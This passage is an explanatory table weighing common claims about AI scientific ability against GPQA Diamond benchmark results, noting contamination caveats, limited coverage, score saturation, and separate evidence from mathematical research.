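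GPT-6 Astra's contributions to open mathematical problems are direct evidence that AI can do some research, regardless of the model's GPQA score.

| Claim | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "The best models answer over 95% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly." | Yes. This is the measured result. |
| "AI beats specialists at hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry." | Yes, provided that leaked questions account for little of its lead. |
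| "AI has PhD-level knowledge of science." | Only in part. The test covers three sciences and samples a small part of each. |
| "AI can do the work of a scientist with a PhD." | No. Answering set questions is only a small part of that work. |
| "AI can't do original research." | No. GPQA doesn't test this, and the results in mathematics contradict it. |
| "AI has stopped improving at science, because GPQA scores have flattened." | No. The test has too few unsolved questions left to show further improvement. |
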